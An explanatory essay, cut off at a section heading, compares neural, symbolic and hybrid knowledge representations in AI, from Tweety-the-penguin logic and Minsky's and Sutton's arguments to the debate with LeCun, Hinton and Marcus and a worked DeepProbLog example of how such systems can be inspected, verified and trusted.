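# Neural, symbolic and hybrid AI: combining knowledge representations, and what can be known about what a machine knows

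## Kinds of knowledge representation, and what it takes to inspect, verify or trust one

A knowledge representation is the form in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system stores what it knows. Here, a machine "knows" something if it holds information it can use, whether or not it is aware of anything. Programmers can write knowledge down as logical sentences, if-then rules, structured descriptions or database tables. These symbolic representations hold knowledge as discrete, named items and combine them by explicit rules. A neural representation holds knowledge in learned numbers inside a neural network. A hybrid system uses both, and the field that studies such combinations is called neurosymbolic AI. A purely neural system takes its answer from a trained network alone, with no solver, database, code execution or checker. The classification depends on a system's internal workings. As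 d'Avila Garcez (2025) points out in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a language model is not neurosymbolic merely because its inputs and outputs are symbols.

The debate over combining representations involves two separate questions. The first is whether a system with several kinds of representation can solve problems that a system with one kind cannot. The second is whether people can find out what the system knows, prove things about it and rely on it with good reason. Answering one does not answer the other. Connecting a language model to a calculator will help it get more sums right, but its network will stay as hard to read as before. A program made of a hundred plain rules may be easy to examine but useless for interpreting a photograph. D'Avila Garcez lists better performance, checks of safety properties and greater trust as separate aims of neurosymbolic research, and each needs its own evidence.

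Small neural networks and statistical models of language date from the 1940s and 1950s, but symbolic methods then dominated AI from about 1965 to the early 1990s, according to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Attempts to encode common sense as logic go back to the field's earliest days, as *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* notes (Davis, 2017), and the Cyc project later pursued the idea on a large scale. In the 1970s and 1980s developers built expert systems, which imitated a specialist's judgement with hand-written rules. These systems broke down easily when information was incomplete or noisy, and writing the rules was slow, a problem known as the knowledge engineering bottleneck (Barua et al., 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic AI*). Neural networks revived after 1986 with the spread of backpropagation, a method for working out how much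 each number in a network contributed to an error. In 2012 a deep network (one with many layers) won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning soon took over vision and speech. The transformer, a network design from 2017, underlies most of today's language models.

### One piece of knowledge in five forms

Birds normally fly. Penguins are birds, but they do not fly. Logicians have used this example for decades because a penguin falls under two generalisations that conflict. Suppose Tweety is a penguin and someone asks whether Tweety flies.

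In classical logic the obvious first attempt, "every bird flies", ends in contradiction: Tweety flies, being a bird, and does not fly, being a penguin. Classical logic permits any conclusion at all from a contradiction, so the whole store of knowledge becomes useless. A repair due to the computer scientist John McCarthy adds a term for abnormal things:

```
For every x:  Penguin(x) → Bird(x)
For every x:  Bird(x) and not Abnormal(x) → Flies(x)
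For every x:  Penguin(x) → not Flies(x)
```

By the last line, Tweety does not fly, so Tweety must be abnormal, since a normal bird would fly. The three lines don't establish that a robin flies, because they allow the robin to be abnormal. McCarthy's method, circumscription, therefore adds the assumption that as few things are abnormal as the other sentences allow. If *A(P)* stands for everything the sentences require of the abnormal things *P*, circumscription asserts *A(P)* ∧ ¬∃*Q* [*A(Q)* ∧ *Q* < *P*]. This means that the set *P* meets the requirements and no smaller set *Q* does. In this example, the set of flying things must be free to change as the set of abnormal things shrinks. The robin is then normal, so it flies.

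This kind of reasoning is non-monotonic, which means that new information can remove an old conclusion. A system given only "Tweety is a bird" concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws that conclusion when it is given "Tweety is a penguin". The drawback of this flexibility is that circumscription relies on second-order logic, which has no complete inference procedure, as *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains. A person who opens the store can still read three sentences with definite meanings and follow the argument about Tweety line by line.

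If-then rules trade some of that generality for easy computation. The encyclopedia entry gives the penguin example as a logic program, in which each conclusion stands to the left of its conditions:

```
flies      ←  bird, not penguin
not-flies  ←  penguin
bird       ←  penguin
```

Here "not penguin" holds whenever the program fails to prove "penguin". A travel agent reasons the same way when they find no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in the database and tell the customer there is none. The program can prove that Tweety is a penguin, so the rule against flying applies and the rule for flying does not. A reader can trace which of the three short rules fired. They can also see that the exception is written into the rule for flying, so someone must edit that rule to add each other kind of flightless bird.

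A frame gathers what is typical of a thing or a situation into one structure, with slots to fill. Minsky (1974) introduced the idea in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, with examples such as a living room and a child's birthday party. Slots normally come already filled with default values, which Minsky described as loosely attached, so that better information can easily displace them. The penguin needs two frames:

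```
BIRD      kind of: animal    flies: yes (default)
PENGUIN   kind of: bird      flies: no
```

To answer the question, a program looks in the penguin frame, finds "no" in the relevant slot and stops. If a robin's frame had nothing in that slot, the program would move up to the bird frame and use the default. A person who opens the store sees something like a filled-in form.

A semantic network represents similar facts as a diagram of labelled points and links. John Sowa's article *Semantic Networks* lists six common types. One is the definitional network, in which "is-a" links connect each category to a broader one and the narrower category inherits the broader one's properties.

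```
Penguin ==is a==> Bird --normally--> flies
Penguin --normally--> does not fly
```

The two paths from "penguin" lead to conflicting conclusions. The specificity principle resolves the conflict. Because penguins are a kind of bird, information about penguins overrides information about birds. This principle can't resolve every conflict. In a well-known example, Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, and Quakers are normally pacifists while Republicans normally are not. A sceptical procedure draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist, while a credulous one accepts either conclusion as permissible. So even when the whole diagram is visible, a reader can't predict the answer without knowing which procedure runs over it.

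An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, image or other item, placed so that similar items lie close together. Training produces the numbers from the contexts in which words appear. "Hard" and "difficult" turn up in similar sentences, so they end up with similar lists. Jurafsky and Martin print an embedding of fifty numbers, which begins 0.2638, −0.3183, −1.095. An embedding for "penguin" would presumably lie near those of other birds, but that would not be enough to answer the question about Tweety, since texts mention penguins and flying together to say that penguins don't fly. A network has to compute an answer from the embeddings of all the words in the question. A person who opens the file sees unlabelled columns of decimals and has no line to correct if the answer is wrong. Minsky (1990) called this opacity in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or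 Neat vs. Scruffy*, an essay in favour of using several representations at once. He meant that the knowledge in a network's coefficients is not accessible outside the network.

The form of a representation affects what knowledge goes into it, as well as how easy it is to read. In *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) compare two early programs for medical diagnosis. MYCIN used rules that connected symptoms to diseases, while INTERNIST matched the patient against frames for typical diseases. The builders therefore had to collect different facts and could overlook different things. On their account, a representation is a stand-in for the world that always leaves something out.

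### How a network stores knowledge, and how a language model produces text

A neural network consists of small computing units in layers. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. A training program sets the weights, without anyone choosing them individually. It feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this for a very large number of examples. In a network for images, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. Whatever the network has learned about penguins is also in the weights, but the training procedure keeps no record of where. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights.

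A large language model is a network of this kind that predicts text. Software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with its embedding. The network then computes a probability for every token that might come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the next token after "So long and thanks for" has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and a 0.33 probability of being "the". The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it predicts enormous quantities of web text token by token and a training program adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Developers then train it further on instructions with sample responses, pairs of responses with one marked as better, and problems whose answers a program can check. When a user asks whether penguins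 fly, the model outputs "No" because training has made that a probable continuation. Finding out whether something like a rule has also formed in the weights takes experiments.

The simplest experiment is to ask the models questions. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) tested seven models and found that their answers resembled human non-monotonic reasoning when exceptions such as penguins came up. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models from 2024 or earlier on 20 patterns of reasoning, including the penguin example. On the less controversial patterns, where guessing would score 50%, the best model scored 96.5%. Answers changed little when invented words such as "zarpies" replaced the familiar nouns, so the models were doing more than recalling facts about birds.

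The researchers then varied the question. When asked questions such as whether one can reasonably infer that David has a tail, given that dogs have a tail and David is a dog, the 28 models correctly answered yes about 80% of the time on average. When asked whether the conclusion follows deductively, they were right only 25% of the time. It does not follow, because "dogs have a tail" allows exceptions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken see two possible explanations: the models may miss the difference between a reasonable inference and a deductively valid one, or they may treat "dogs" as "all dogs". Some models may simply tend to answer yes. These scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the uncertainty about their cause is still relevant. With the logic program, by contrast, a reader can check whether "birds fly" allows exceptions by looking for the words "not penguin".

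### Inspecting, verifying and trusting

Inspecting a system means looking at its internal state to find out what it knows or how it reached an answer. Verifying it means proving, or checking exhaustively, that the system or its output meets a specification, which is a formal statement of requirements. Trust in a system is warranted when evidence about its future behaviour justifies relying on it. Any one of these is possible without the others, though people often want all three and speak as if they came together.

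Anyone can inspect the logic program for penguins in a few seconds. But nobody has specified what it must do, let alone verified that it does it, and relying on it for birds in general would be a mistake. If an ostrich is recorded as a bird, the program finds no proof that it is a penguin and concludes that it flies. A reader who thinks of ostriches can spot the fault at once. In a program of ten thousand rules, the same fault would be just as visible in principle but much harder to find.

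A system can be verified without being understood or deserving trust. A small network could have twenty yes-or-no inputs, one of them meaning "penguin", and an output meaning "flies". A computer can run all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) input combinations and establish that the output is never "yes" when the penguin input is on. The network then provably meets that specification, even if nobody understands its weights. It may still be wrong about ostriches, which the specification does not mention, or about a real penguin if whoever fills in the inputs mistakes it for a puffin. Davis and colleagues make the same point about logic: "Sound reasoning cannot save us" if the model of the world is wrong. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a proof written in a formal language, have the same limit. They can certify a proof that came from an unreadable network, but people still have to judge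 whether the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

Trust can also rest on a system's observed behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust and allow two sources of warrant, a system's reasoning and its behaviour. Trust in a network that sorts photographs of birds might be warranted by behaviour alone, after many thousands of correct answers on pictures from the cameras it will be used with. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) defends this sort of trust using the example of an opaque military system that works as intended in all of a great many test conditions, and adds that people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a matching general theory in philosophy, computational reliabilism,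 under which a person is justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task.

The definition depends on the words "for that task". A reliable system usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases people use it for, and a test record is good evidence of this only to the extent that the tests resemble those cases. The bird sorter's record on one set of cameras gives little reason for confidence about another set in a different climate. The comparison with human beings is also weaker than it seems, because people have long experience of how other people go wrong and much less of how a new kind of network does.

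Explaining the network's answers does not fill the gap. Even a faithful explanation, one that matches the computation that produced the answer, describes the network and not the birds. Suppose a faithful explanation shows that the sorter labels a bird flightless when there is snow in the background. This is useful because the user learns to be wary of the label on a picture of a robin in snow, but it gives no reason to believe that snow makes birds flightless. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that the problem persists even when the model is reliable, because a correct account of what the model computes, combined with evidence that its predictions are accurate, still does not justify a conclusion about how the world is structured.

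## Minsky's argument for several representations, and Sutton's against building knowledge in

In a 1990 essay, reprinted in *AI Magazine* in 1991, Minsky wrote, "To solve really hard problems, we'll have to use several different representations." Some AI researchers at the time wrote rules and others trained networks, and Minsky thought the popular press was mistaken to treat the two kinds of work as rivals. He argued, roughly, that the way a system represents things determines which of them it will treat as similar. Each representation therefore suits some problems and not others, and a system with only one is stuck when that one fails. A system for hard problems needs several representations and a way to switch between them.

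### How a representation fixes what counts as similar

No new problem exactly matches an old one, so to do better than blind search, a system has to find similar past cases that are likely to help. Which cases count as similar depends on the purpose. In Minsky's example, two armchairs with the same shape may be equally comfortable but differ greatly in weight, fragility or cost. A program that stores only shapes will treat them as the same, so it can't help someone choose the one that is easier to carry.

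He takes a sharper example from logic. Let A, B, C and D be statements that are each true or false, and let AB mean that A and B are both true. Then compare these three expressions:

```
A or B or C or D
AB or AC or AD or BC or BD or CD
ABC or ABD or ACD or BCD
```

The top line is true when at least one of the four letters is true, the middle line when at least two are, and the bottom line when at least three are. If only A and C are true, for example, the top line is true because it contains A, the middle line is true because it contains AC, and the bottom line is false because each of its terms needs three true letters. The lines look unrelated, however. They share no terms, and a program that compared them by number of terms would pair the top line with the bottom one, since each has four and the middle line has six.

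Minsky rewrites the expressions as S(1), S(2) and S(3). He defines S(n) as "n of" the letters being true, but it has to mean *at least* n, because all three expressions are true when all four letters are. In this notation the expressions differ only in the number, so it is easy to see that S(2) lies between the other two.

A single unit of a neural network can compute all three. It receives a 1 for each true letter and a 0 for each false one, every weight is 1, and it responds when the total reaches a threshold of one, two or three. The expressions are similar in this form too, since only the threshold changes. But no choice of weights and threshold makes a single unit respond exactly when an odd number of letters is true. A larger network can do it, and so can a short program that counts. Even with four letters, a form that makes some questions easy makes others awkward.

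### What logic, rules and networks do badly

Logic is clear and has a large body of mathematics behind it, but Minsky complained that a logical rule applies only to cases that match it exactly, so logic makes no use of near misses, suggestive clues or analogies. Circumscription, the method that allowed the penguin to be an abnormal bird, handles exceptions to a rule but doesn't help a system use a rule whose conditions almost hold. Minsky argued that outside mathematics, people should read "for all X, P(X)" as shorthand for the weaker claim that, in the present context, assuming P of a thing will probably help with certain goals if one also uses suitable methods of inference.

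Minsky also objected to the usual restriction to first-order logic, in which sentences describe objects but predicates cannot describe one another. He thought a system with this restriction could not record what its own knowledge was good for. That claim is too strong, since a logician can name each sentence and then describe the named sentences, but the workaround is clumsy.

If-then rules had done better in commercial use. When a rule-based system fails, a programmer adds another rule, and at first this works well. As rules accumulate, each new one becomes more likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways. The programmer must also decide what happens when no rule fits exactly, and choosing the closest one again requires a definition of "close". When two rules conflict, Minsky suggested ignoring both and consulting another kind of knowledge. In the Nixon example, a system might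 ignore the generalisations about Quakers and Republicans and look up how Nixon voted.

Networks could group similar items, recognise patterns and cope with noisy or incomplete input. But Minsky expected a large uniform network, with little built-in structure, to do only what it had learned, and generally to need a complete change of weights for a different task. A network that recognised a shape shown alone might miss the same shape in a crowded scene, because it would have to work out which features belonged to which object. He expected similar trouble with the nested phrases of ordinary language. He and Seymour Papert had also argued, in their book *Perceptrons*, that the more closely a network's parts interact, the fewer separate things it can do at once.

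To solve a hard problem, a system may have to try one option, follow up its consequences and then return to the starting point without forgetting what it found. The networks Minsky was criticising also had nowhere to keep such partial results, but he thought this could be fixed fairly easily by adding enough short-term memory.

### "Mary gave Jack the book"

Minsky thought that common sense draws on many kinds of knowledge at once. He suggested that when someone hears "Mary gave Jack the book", their mind unconsciously produces a picture of the scene and a sense of how the action feels in the body. It also produces a script for how giving usually goes, the two people's roles and social motives, default assumptions about Mary, Jack and the book, and expectations about what happened before and what will happen next.

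These are useful for different things. The listener can work out from the script that Jack now has the book, and can assume from the defaults that it is small enough to hold in one hand. If the next sentence is "He already had two copies", the picture of the scene doesn't help, and the listener has to use motives and expectations to see why Jack might be disappointed.

Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* describes how these representations could be combined. In it, a mind consists of many simple agents grouped into agencies. Each agency represents things in its own way and cannot interpret the inner workings of the others, so it learns only to use their results. Managing agencies work from summaries of what their subordinates do, and switch methods when one gets stuck. Minsky proposed several mechanisms to keep the agencies working on the same subject. One is the polyneme, a signal that activates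 corresponding entries in different representations, so that the word "book" might call up a shape in one agency and a typical use in another.

Minsky presented this as conjecture, supported mainly by the observation that the brain has many specialised parts. He thought AI should follow the example of biology, where evolution accumulates special-purpose machinery, rather than physics, where a few principles explain a great deal. The essay describes no working program of this kind. It also does not discuss two conditions that switching between representations depends on. First, a manager has to detect that a method has failed, which is difficult when the method returns a confident wrong answer. Second, the alternatives have to fail on different occasions. If the listener misheard, and Mark rather than Mary gave Jack the book, every representation that includes Mary is wrong at once.

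### Opacity, in networks and in symbols

Minsky called opacity the "most serious" limitation of networks, mainly because of how it limits the system itself rather than human oversight. In a mind made of many agencies, one agency often needs to use knowledge held by another, which is hard if that knowledge is spread over a mass of weights and can't be separated into parts. He argued that opacity also slows learning, because a system can hardly credit an idea for a success, or revise it, if it never represented the idea separately. He therefore expected a network to stop improving at some level of difficulty unless it could turn what it had learned into clear, separate concepts.

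He did not expect researchers to solve this problem easily, and suspected it was so hard that brains had evolved little ability to read their own networks. He thought that some agencies instead learn to model others, mostly by observing them from outside and generalising, "as though they were like miniature scientists". Such a model can be useful even if its details are wrong, whereas a perfect model would only duplicate the network. In his account, people understand themselves in much the same way, which is why introspection rarely gives them real insight.

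That remedy can support warranted trust, which can rest on observed behaviour, but it does not allow inspection. It also does not provide a faithful explanation, because Minsky's observer builds only a rough model from concepts it already has. Later researchers have tried to look inside networks directly, and their experiments test whether he was too pessimistic.

Minsky also did not think that designers should always avoid opaque parts. People often decide by adding up evidence, and even when they could analyse the decision, it may not be worth the time. His theory in *The Society of Mind* predicts incomprehensible representations at every level of a mind.

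Symbolic expressions can also be hard to understand. The statement that at least ten of twenty letters are true, written in the style of the three expressions above, has 184,756 terms of ten letters each. Each term is precise, but someone reading them one by one would have little hope of guessing what they mean together. Minsky thought that networks and large formulas fail in the same way, because both lose the intermediate-sized concepts that people use to find an analogy or explain a structure. Having symbolic parts therefore doesn't guarantee that a hybrid system is readable.

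### Sutton's bitter lesson

Minsky expected future designers to combine "huge pre-programmed reservoirs of commonsense knowledge" with learning machines that began with no knowledge at all. Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that building in knowledge eventually holds back progress. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying things and receiving rewards. He wrote that over seventy years of AI, researchers had repeatedly built in what they knew about a subject. This always helped in the short term, and they found it satisfying. Then progress levelled off, and a method that used far more computation overtook theirs. He argued that this happens because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed.

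Sutton gives four main cases. In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. In Go, researchers put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search. That effort proved "irrelevant, or worse" some twenty years later, when programs combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Deep learning later used even more computation and less human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers had written programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern networks use none of these methods and have only convolution and a few similar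 assumptions built in, yet according to Sutton they perform much better.

Four cases chosen with hindsight don't establish a law, and Sutton doesn't claim they do. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called the lesson an empirical observation about seventy years of history that need not apply to the next seventy. The vision case also supports the lesson less clearly than it seems to, because people designed convolution. Convolution applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so the network treats a shape as the same shape wherever it appears. This builds in a symmetry, and symmetries are on Sutton's own list of things researchers should stop building in. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses convolution as evidence for the opposite lesson, that a little built-in structure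 can make learning far more efficient.

Language models don't settle the matter either. Many people cite the essay to argue for making them bigger, but Sutton described them in his interview with Patel as both a way to use massive computation and a way of "putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually.

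Sutton still objected to hybrids in 2025, when he told *Nature* that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The feature also appeared in *Scientific American* as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*

### Whether the lesson applies to search and checkers

In that sentence Sutton treats "symbolic" and "manually crafted" as nearly the same, but the two can differ. His essay names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation grows, and search in chess is a symbolic procedure in which the program generates positions by explicit rules and compares them. Scientific American obscures this by saying that people fed the winning chess programs with game data, whereas Sutton credits search. The magazine's article also notes that Stockfish, which it calls the best chess program today, combines a neural network with a symbolic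 tree of allowable moves.

The rules that define a task differ from advice on how to do it well. In chess, the list of legal moves defines the game, while "control the centre" is advice. The researchers in Sutton's stories lost because they had built advice into their systems. A proof assistant such as Lean is like the list of legal moves because it checks whether a step is valid but doesn't suggest which step to try next.

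Sutton's later remarks give a reason to welcome checkers. In the interview with Patel, he complains chiefly that a language model has no real goal and, in ordinary use, gets no feedback about what it should have said. He makes an exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof. A proof checker supplies the feedback he finds missing. This defence does not cover a database of hand-written facts about everyday life. His lesson still applies there, because nobody can write down rules that separate all good answers from bad ones.

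Some experimental results fit this narrower reading. Lappin (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI*, reviewed systems of two designs. In one, researchers insert symbolic structure into the network. Adding diagrams of grammatical structure to BERT, an early transformer, mostly raised accuracy by 1% to 2%. Such gains tended to shrink when the plain networks received more training data, as Sutton would predict. In the other design, the network and a symbolic reasoner stay separate and communicate. These systems did better, and Lappin considers them closer to what Minsky proposed. He calls the comparison a conjecture that needs more testing, particularly with newer models.

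### What LeCun and Hinton object to

Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, have both argued against hybrids, but for different reasons. LeCun's objection is partly technical. He said in an interview for AI Podcast Clips that logic-based models of reasoning are discrete and "therefore incompatible with gradient-based learning". Training makes small adjustments to the weights, but a rule either fires or does not, so a small change usually has no effect on the result and gives no indication of which way to adjust the weights.

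The computer scientist Vaishak Belle replies in *On the relevance of logic for AI* that critics of logic often have only its simplest form in mind. In fuzzy logic, a statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and the degree of "α and β" can be the smaller of their two degrees. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the result is 0.4. Raising β slightly raises the result, so a training program can use the formula to make small adjustments. A hybrid can also leave its symbolic part out of training, as when a language model sends a sum to a calculator. LeCun's objection therefore applies only to some ways of combining neural and symbolic parts.

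LeCun made a broader case in 2022 with the philosopher Jacob Browning in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They accept that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but deny that designers have to build that ability in, since a network might learn it from examples, much as they think people do. They argue that forcing all reasoning through a hand-built module would create a needless bottleneck and might prevent the network from finding solutions no programmer had thought of. They add that researchers have worked on hybrids since the 1980s without finding a "silver bullet". Still, they write that "People should go with what works", and they don't want anyone to stop working on hybrids.

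Hinton argues from how brains work. In MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), he guessed that "symbols just exist out there in the external world" and that thinking consists of operations on long lists of numbers. In a 2023 interview that Belle quotes, he pointed out that crows solve puzzles without language, by changing the strengths of connections between neurons. He told Yascha Mounk that symbolic AI was wrong to start from deliberate reasoning instead of the perception and intuition that people share with other animals. According to The Next Web (2020), he has disparaged hybrid AI by comparing it to combining electric motors with internal combustion engines. In the MIT Technology Review interview, though, he called the symbolic approach "a perfectly reasonable thing to try".

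The crows show that connections between neurons can support some clever behaviour without language, but not that engineers have to work the same way. Belle notes that aeroplanes fly without feathers, and that people developed number theory and built calculators long before they knew much about neurons.

### The case that Belle and Marcus make for hybrids

Marcus replied to Browning and LeCun that where an ability comes from is a separate question from how it works. If a system learns to manipulate symbols and then uses both symbols and a network, he wrote, "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". That is a fair use of the word, but it leaves the two sides less to argue about. If a network learned symbolic operations inside its own weights, Marcus could count that as a success for symbols and LeCun as one for networks, but the network's users would still be unable to read it.

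Belle and Marcus (2026) make a fuller case for building hybrids in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. They argue that purely neural systems have trouble with structured reasoning, need large amounts of data and don't easily absorb expert knowledge. Such systems are also hard to explain, offer no guarantees and do badly when conditions differ from those in training. They conclude that hybrids are a promising and "perhaps only" way to overcome these limits.

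Later results have weakened the evidence about reasoning. Belle and Marcus cite planning tests from 2022 and studies by Apple and Salesforce from 2025, and infer that a logical solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable". In 2022 Marcus drew a similar conclusion from Minerva, then a leading model, which scored 50% on a difficult high-school mathematics exam and had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers. Three years later, Patel reminded Sutton that language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

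Belle and Marcus's point about guarantees doesn't depend on test scores. A network computes probabilities over possible outputs, so an output that breaks a rule may remain possible even if it is very rare. Not every hybrid solves this, and Belle and Marcus say that neurosymbolic AI is no magic solution for trustworthiness. They warn that a network penalised in training for breaking a rule may still break it, and may learn something different from what its designers intended. To exclude violations, a system has to check each output or make forbidden outputs impossible to produce.

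They argue less convincingly that anyone who rejects the view that "scaling is all you need" will find it difficult to envision an alternative to hybrids. Someone can doubt that size alone is enough and still pursue new kinds of network. Browning and LeCun also reject that view, and expect progress from better learning methods, world models and working memory. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that deep learning would need "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs".

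In a footnote to the paper, Belle and Marcus leave open whether adding a Python interpreter to a language model makes it neurosymbolic in the same way that adding a logic solver would. If it does, any chatbot that can run code is already a hybrid. The claim that AI needs hybrids would then be much easier to satisfy, and it would offer less support for the elaborate combinations of logic and learning that many neurosymbolic researchers work on.

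### Whether one network could learn the representations

Even if hard problems require several representations, people may not have to design them. Minsky saw this gap in his argument and imagined a supporter of networks asking why people shouldn't build "one single, huge net" that learns everything. He granted that this was possible in principle, since evolution had produced the human brain in a similar way, but he objected that evolution had needed a billion years and "octillions of lives" to do it.

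That objection has weakened, partly because computation has become vastly cheaper, as Sutton stresses. A language model also has a better starting point than evolution did, because it trains on text in which people have already recorded much of what they know. Minsky's list of representations includes neural networks, procedures and natural language. A model that plans in English and then writes a short program uses all three, though no programmer built a separate module for each. Finding out whether several distinct representations also form inside its weights requires experiments on its internal workings.

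The better argument for separate, designed parts is that they can provide independent checks. Minsky wanted several agencies to supervise each agency, so that no single one could take control. When a language model checks its own plan, the same weights produce both the plan and the check, so one mistake can affect both. A calculator or proof checker works by a different method and is unlikely to make the same mistake. This argument doesn't show that the model's knowledge of birds or books should also be in symbols.

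### Which of Minsky's predictions failed

Minsky's prediction about specialisation was wrong. He thought that giving a trained network a new task would generally mean changing all its weights. A single language model can switch between translating, summarising and writing code when the user changes the instructions, without any change to its weights.

Minsky also doubted that networks could handle nested phrases in general, but language models now do so routinely. Sutton told Patel that the success of networks with language had surprised him. Lappin reports that transformers have equalled or surpassed people on a wide range of difficult tasks and have "all but displaced symbolic systems".

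The trouble with crowded scenes lasted longer. In 2022, Browning and LeCun reported that the image generator DALL-E, when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. Minsky had described this fault, in which a network attaches the right features to the wrong objects.

Minsky's view of memory is harder to judge. Patel describes language models that start on a mathematics problem, recognise that their approach is wrong and try another, which is close to what Minsky thought would be difficult for uniform networks. But these models write out their steps as text and can read them back, which gives them the short-term memory he prescribed. The transformer also differs somewhat from the networks he criticised. It is fairly uniform, because it repeats the same kind of block many times, but its designers gave it a mechanism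 for looking back at earlier words. A defender of Minsky could call that mechanism the extra architecture he asked for, though it bears little resemblance to the specialised agencies and control scripts that he expected designers to borrow from symbolic AI.

Minsky also predicted that uniform networks would begin to fail beyond a certain size. He never gave the size, and he allowed that it might be "quite large enough for our purposes". No result could therefore refute the prediction, but models with hundreds of billions of weights have made it less useful as a warning.

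In 2025 Lappin still described transformers as "computationally opaque". But the connection Minsky drew between opacity and ability now looks doubtful. He expected networks to stop improving unless they could turn their knowledge into clear concepts, yet they have kept improving while people remain largely unable to interpret them. His prediction could still be right if networks do develop such concepts in a form that nobody has yet learned to recognise.

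## How neural and symbolic parts are joined

The builder of a hybrid must decide what the neural and symbolic parts pass to each other, and whether they do so during training, during use, or both. Researchers classify the options in several ways and have not agreed on one. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes a well-known scale of six types, from conventional neural networks to a complete fusion of both parts, which nobody had achieved when the scale's author drew it up. None of the five designs below fuses the parts completely. They differ in how much a person can read while the system runs, and in whether the rules still constrain the system at that stage.

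### A network that names symbols for a logic program

In DeepProbLog, a network reads the raw input and a logic program reasons about what the network has read. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, explain it with a task in which the system sees two images of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. Slightly simplified, the program has two lines:

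```
digit(Image, N)    with the probability that the network gives to N
sum(A, B, Total)   ←  digit(A, M) and digit(B, N) and Total = M + N
```

The first line is a neural predicate, which sends an image to the network and gets back a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The second line is an ordinary rule about addition. Each training example consists of two images and the sum of their digits, with no labels for the individual digits.

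Suppose the network reads the first image as 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the second as 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Two combinations add up to 3:

```
first is 1, second is 2:   0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
first is 2, second is 1:   0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
the sum is 3:                          0.40
```

Multiplying this way assumes that the two readings are independent. The same calculation gives 0.06 for a sum of 1, 0.46 for 2 and 0.08 for 4, so the system outputs 2.

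If the correct sum is 3, training has to change the digit reader without a label showing which image it misread. The addition rule narrows the possibilities. The first image can't be a 0, and the probabilities of the two remaining combinations, 0.28 and 0.12, are rescaled to 0.7 and 0.3 so that they sum to 1.

| | Network's reading | Reading given a sum of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First image is 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
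| First image is 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| First image is 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Second image is 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second image is 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to move the network's readings towards the right-hand column. With the usual kind of output layer, the training signal for each digit's score equals the difference between the two columns. The second image gets the larger correction, away from 1 and towards 2. If the readings matched the right-hand column, the probability of 3 would rise from 0.40 to 0.58 and the system would answer correctly. This example alone doesn't show whether the digits are 1 and 2 or 2 and 1, but the same network reads every image, so training on other sums helps to distinguish them. The addition rule needs no training, and the trained digit reader also works in programs that add longer numbers.

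While the system runs, a person can read the digit probabilities, the rule and the combinations behind an answer, and can correct a misread digit to get a new sum. They can't see why the network read a particular pen stroke as a 1. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols. Correct sums also don't prove that the network's "1" means one, because a hybrid can satisfy its rules with symbols that have unintended meanings.

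### Rules as a training penalty

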